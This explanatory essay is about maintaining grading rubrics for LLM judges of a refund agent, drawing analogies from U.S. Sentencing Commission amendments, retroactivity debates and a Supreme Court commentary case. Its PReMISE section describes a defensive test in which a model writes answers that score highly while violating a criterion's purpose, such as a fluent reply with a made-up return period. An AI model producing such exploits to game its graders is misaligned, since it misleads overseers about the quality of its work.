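None of these percentages is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people choose whether to appeal. In the example with 10,940 flags, suppose every flag leads to a penalty and 5 percent of both innocent people and violators appeal. About 500 innocent people and 48 violators would then appeal. A perfect appeal body would reverse 91 percent of the appealed penalties, but about 9,490 wrongful penalties would still stand because nobody appealed them.

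Appeals are more useful for finding where the mistakes are than for counting them. If most successful appeals against the shop's enforcer concern the exception for faulty goods, the shop knows which clause to examine first. To estimate how many mistakes remain, it also has to review a random sample of the penalties nobody appealed and of the actions the enforcer allowed.

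## Revising the rubric and its explanatory notes

The shop may learn from appeals that its exception for faulty goods causes most of the enforcer's mistakes. Someone then has to rewrite the exception and decide what to do about customers already penalised under the old wording. The U.S. Sentencing Commission has dealt with both problems in most years since 1987.

### The yearly amendment cycle

Courts report their sentences and reasons to the Commission, whose staff use them to count how often judges apply each provision. The Commission considers these counts alongside public comments when it decides what to change.

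An amendment cycle takes about a year. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026), the Commission proposed priorities for the current cycle in June 2026 and settled them after reading public comments. It also plans regional meetings to hear how the system works in practice. In the previous cycle, it voted for seven amendments on 16 April 2026 (Resch, *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, 2026). It sent them to Congress two weeks later, with an effective date of 1 November. Amendments take effect on the date the Commission sets unless Congress passes a law to change or block them.

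### What the Commission changed in 2026

The U.S. Sentencing Commission publishes a reason with each amendment. These are four of the main ones:

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Deleted 26 of the 298 "specific offense characteristics", which adjust the offence level for particular facts | No court had applied them in five years |
| Raised the dollar thresholds and fines | Prices rose 36 percent between 2014 and 2025 |
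| Added "fentanyl-related substances" to the drug tables | Congress passed a law about them in 2025 |
| Simplified the rules for sentencing several counts together | Courts often found the old rules confusing |

An unused provision should be re-examined, but disuse alone is a weak reason to delete it. One of the 26 provisions added five offense levels if someone died in an aircraft hijacking. Its removal may do little harm in court, because a judge can still sentence above the range. A fixed scoring formula doesn't allow that kind of adjustment. The shop should therefore keep its criterion against threats, even if it has never been applied because the refund agent has never threatened a customer.

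Deletions also require changes elsewhere. When the Commission removed one paragraph from the drug guideline, it had to renumber eight others and correct references in three other guidelines. The shop can avoid this by giving each criterion a permanent identifier and never reusing it.

Inflation can change a rule's effect while its wording stays the same. As prices rose, frauds that did less real harm crossed the old thresholds. The shop's $100 approval limit will likewise apply to more ordinary refunds each year. Even a mechanical update involves choices, such as how to round the new amounts. In the Commission's inflation update, which used rounded amounts, the fraud table's $95,000 threshold rose by 58 percent, to $150,000, while the next one rose by only 33 percent, from $150,000 to $200,000.

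The Commission also tests proposals on past cases. It considered, but did not adopt, a proposal to remove half of the fraud table's 16 tiers. Together with the inflation update, this would have affected 66 percent of the people sentenced under the relevant guidelines in fiscal year 2024, according to Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*.

Two changes in one package can hide each other. The old Manual gave the example of a defendant who robbed four banks. In the most serious robbery he displayed a gun and took $21,000, which put that count at level 28, and the other three counts were at level 22. Applying the two relevant amendments separately and then together gives:

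| Rules | Most serious count | Increase for the other three | Combined level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 28 | +3 | 31 |
| New dollar thresholds only | 27 | +3 | 30 |
| New rule for several counts only | 28 | +4 | 32 |
| Both | 27 | +4 | 31 |

Someone who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that nothing had changed for this defendant. A rubric author who edits a clause and replaces the judge model on the same day can make the same mistake.

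### When a new rule applies to old cases

Suppose two people each commit a $100,000 fraud. The loss adds eight levels under the old table and six under the new one, so the date of sentencing could make a difference of two levels. Some defence lawyers persuaded judges to take the 2026 changes into account before November, according to Law360's *Why Wait?*

The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) explains in a memo on the 2026 amendments that when it lowers a range, it must decide separately whether the reduction applies to people already in prison. Courts may not apply the reduction to old sentences unless at least four commissioners vote to allow it. The Commission held no hearing on the question in 2026, and said that at most three commissioners might have supported applying the inflation update to past cases.

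The main argument for reopening old sentences is that people who did the same thing should not serve different terms because they were sentenced at different times. FAMM, a sentencing reform group, made this argument when the Commission applied changes to criminal history scores retroactively in 2023, citing estimates that more than 18,000 people could have their sentences cut by an average of about 14 months. In *Why prisoners continue to serve sentences that Congress has deemed unjust* (Reason, 2026), Jacob Sullum objects to a similar default for statutes, under which reforms usually leave old sentences unchanged.

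Opponents reply that courts have limited time and that victims and others need to be able to rely on a sentence being final. A Senate committee wrote in 1983 that it did not expect courts to revisit sentences after minor reductions.

The Commission lists three factors for deciding whether to apply an amendment to old cases: the amendment's purpose, the size of the change, and how hard it would be to apply retroactively. Sentencing Matters Substack's *Considering Again When the U.S. Sentencing Commission Should Apply Guideline Amendments Retroactively* (2026) criticises this list because each side can use the same factor. For example, supporters of reopening old cases can argue that a small change would cause little disruption or that a large one would correct a greater injustice. In 2024 federal defenders and the Justice Department applied the factors to the same amendments and reached opposite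 conclusions.

A better test is whether the old decision was wrong when it was made. Inflation alone does not show that a 2015 sentence for a $100,000 fraud was too long, because the money was worth more then. The argument for a shorter sentence is much stronger for someone sentenced in October 2026 under thresholds that were already out of date. Similarly, the shop should reopen a customer's account if it closed the account because the enforcer misread "never really worked", but it has no similar reason to revisit old refusals if it later raises its approval limit to keep up with prices.

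The argument about workload is weaker for the shop than for a court, because a model can regrade thousands of transcripts overnight. Staff would have to review only cases where the verdict changed and a penalty was still in force.

A harsher rule should apply only to conduct that comes after it. The Commission kept the old fine tables for offences committed between November 2015 and the end of October 2026, to avoid punishing people under a rule that did not exist when they acted. Similarly, if the shop adopts a stricter definition of fraud, it should not use it to punish customers for claims made before the change.

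### Do the explanatory notes bind the judge?

The notes that explain a rule can also change its meaning. The Commission publishes commentary with its guidelines, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court heard argument in *Beaird v. United States* about the commentary's force.

Kendrick Beaird, who had felony convictions, pleaded guilty to possessing a gun. The guideline recommends a longer sentence if the gun can take a "large capacity magazine", which the commentary defines as one that holds more than 15 rounds. Beaird's held 17. Balls & Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026) describes his argument that 17 rounds is an ordinary size today and that the judge therefore should not have deferred to the commentary.

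The Supreme Court had earlier held that the commentary is generally authoritative. But in *Loper Bright* (2024), it ended courts' deference to executive agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. Justice Gorsuch wanted to apply the same reasoning to the commentary, and objected to a "topsy-turvy world where commentary is binding but the guidelines aren't". Chief Justice Roberts doubted that *Loper Bright* was relevant, because the Commission belongs to the judicial branch and gives advice that judges need not follow. Justice Alito asked how a judge could decide what "large" means without the Commission's number. Beaird's lawyer suggested a comparison with the average gun, which Alito found unworkable.

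Most of the justices seemed inclined to keep some deference. Some also worried that a ruling for Beaird would lead thousands of people to ask for new sentences, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*. The Court had not announced a decision by early December 2026.

Alito's question matters to a rubric author because nobody can work out the number 15 from the word "large". Whoever writes the note is therefore making a policy choice, which is left to the judge model if there is no note.

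### When the criteria, examples and prompt conflict

Suppose the shop's rubric gives a score of 3 for an unapproved refund above $100. A note added last month includes delivery charges in the total. An older example gives a score of 2 to an agent that refunded $95 for a coat and $12 for delivery without approval. The judge's prompt also contains the instruction "if unsure, choose the lower score". This material could support a score of either 2 or 3.

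The shop should decide in advance which text governs when texts conflict. A sensible order of priority is the written policy, the criteria, the notes, the examples and then the prompt. A note may settle a question that a criterion leaves open, such as whether delivery counts, but may not change the criterion's $100 figure. Examples illustrate the rules above them, and the prompt should cover only procedure, such as the format of the answer. Under this order, the coat scores 3, and somebody must correct the example.

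This order gives the notes force, so the people who approve the criteria should approve the notes too. Otherwise an engineer could change the policy by editing a note. The Commission put its 2026 changes to the guidelines and commentary in one package, with the same published reasons.

The judge model might not follow the order of precedence described in the prompt. The shop can test this by writing 20 transcripts on which an example contradicts a criterion or note, and counting how often the judge follows the example. These transcripts belong in the permanent test set because a new judge model may behave differently.

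### Four tests for a reusable rubric

PReMISE, a system by Roy and colleagues, treats each combination of model and rubric as a separate evaluator and tests a rubric in four ways.

Three judge models check whether each criterion covers one behaviour, is consistent, depends only on facts in the record, gives concrete conditions for high and low scores, and has a clear scope.

**Reliability.** The system measures agreement between judges, changes between repeated runs, and changes after harmless rewording.

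Preference fit measures whether the criteria apply to the cases at hand and whether they help a judge pick the answer people preferred.

**Resistance to attack.** One model reads a criterion and writes an answer that should score well while violating its purpose. Another model, which does not see the score, checks whether the answer really is an exploit. Then

fool rate = (confirmed exploits that score at least 7 out of 10) / (all attempts)

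Roy and colleagues give an example similar to the refund shop's problem. A fluent reply with a made-up 60-day return period may score high on a rubric for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers, even though the real period is 30 days.

PReMISE can also write a rubric from pairs of answers that people have compared, and then repair it in two ways. First, it keeps only the criteria on which the preferred answers usually score higher. Second, it closes loopholes by giving a model correct and incorrect verdicts, borderline cases and successful attacks for each criterion, and having the model propose an edit. The edit might split the criterion, cap the score for a certain fault, or list things that earn no credit. PReMISE accepts the edit only if the fool rate falls on a separate set of cases and agreement between judges does not fall by more than a fixed amount.

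The team compared the results with rubrics from other methods on four datasets of human preferences:

| Rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Fool rate (%) | Preferred answer picked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7 | 67.5 |
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0 | 68.2 |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7 | 68.7 |
| PReMISE, first draft | 0.531 | 46.4 | 65.0 |
| After keeping only criteria that fit preferences | 0.499 | 43.2 | 68.6 |
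| After closing loopholes, with agreement protected | 0.519 | 36.0 | 64.9 |
| After closing loopholes, with agreement unprotected | 0.488 | 29.9 | 64.8 |

Judges agreed almost equally well under the Inverse CAI and AgentEval rubrics, but attackers fooled them far more often under Inverse CAI. Judges using Auto-Rubric were hard to fool and the most accurate, but they often disagreed, and on one dataset an average of only 3 percent of the rubric's criteria applied to a given prompt. Closing PReMISE's loopholes did not help judges pick the preferred answer. A team that tracks only one of these measures could easily miss a serious fault.

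The fool rates are approximate because human annotators confirmed only about 73 percent of the exploits that the checking model reported. PReMISE is also not meant for firm policy limits that should override people's preferences. The refund policy contains several such limits, and customers may prefer an agent that refunds everything. The shop can still use the attack test and the rule for accepting edits, but it should rely on its experts' labels instead of popular preferences.

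### A routine for changing versions

A version number should cover everything that can change a score, including the criteria, notes, examples, prompt, formula, judge model and settings. Locking the rubric's text prevents unrecorded edits, but it does not detect a supplier's update to the model. The grader's operator should store the version number with every score.

It also needs a fixed set of transcripts with expert labels. If it has 400, it can use 200 to develop new wording and hold back the other 200 for the final check. After any change to the rubric or the judge, it regrades the transcripts and lists every verdict that differs. Between revisions it logs overrides by criterion and reason, because a cluster like the one about the courier strike points to a gap in the rubric.

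The held-back transcripts help the shop avoid choosing a wording that did well only by chance. Suppose it tries 20 new wordings, each of which changes 12 verdicts, and each change is as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The chance that at least one wording corrects nine or more of its 12 is about 78 percent, even though none is better than the original. That wording would probably show no gain on fresh transcripts. Once the shop has edited the rubric to fit the held-back cases, experts need to label new ones.

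### Twelve changed verdicts out of 200

Version 8 of the refund rubric adds a definition of a fault report. On the 200 held-back transcripts, it changes 12 verdicts on whether the agent seriously broke the policy. The shop first reruns version 7 to see how much of this could be noise, and three verdicts change.

It then compares the 12 new verdicts with the expert labels, and separates the 40 transcripts that mention a possible fault from the rest. Here are two results it might find:

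| Transcripts | Result A: now right | Result A: now wrong | Result B: now right | Result B: now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible fault (40) | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All others (160) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Total (200) | 10 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

Result A looks like a correction. Most of the changes are where the new definition should matter, and ten of the 12 make the verdict match the experts'. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. There were two changes elsewhere, about as many as the shop would expect based on the plain rerun.

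Result B looks like drift, an unintended change in how the judge grades, because nine verdicts changed on transcripts that the definition should not affect. The split of seven to five is also no evidence of greater accuracy, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 77 percent of the time. The shop should keep version 7 while it finds out whether the new text interferes with other criteria or the supplier changed the model.

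This comparison assumes that the expert labels still match the policy. If the shop has also extended its time limit from 30 to 45 days, the experts must relabel the affected transcripts first, or correct verdicts will count as errors.

Even a correct revision can make old and new scores hard to compare. Suppose that in Result A ten verdicts changed from breach to no breach and two changed the other way. If 60 of the 200 transcripts were breaches under version 7, then 52 are breaches under version 8. The breach rate falls from 30 to 26 percent, although the agent's behavior hasn't changed. A chart that switched versions in June would wrongly show an improvement.

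Regrading a random sample of each earlier month with version 8 is a better remedy than subtracting four points from those months. The four-point difference has a margin of error of about three points either way, and a test set usually contains more difficult cases than an ordinary month. If the shop has deleted the old transcripts, it should mark a break in the chart.

Comparisons between agents graded under version 7 may also require regrading. If eight of the ten verdicts that changed to "no breach" belonged to the electronics agent, version 7 made that agent look worse than the clothing agent, and the shop should regrade both before relying on the old ranking.
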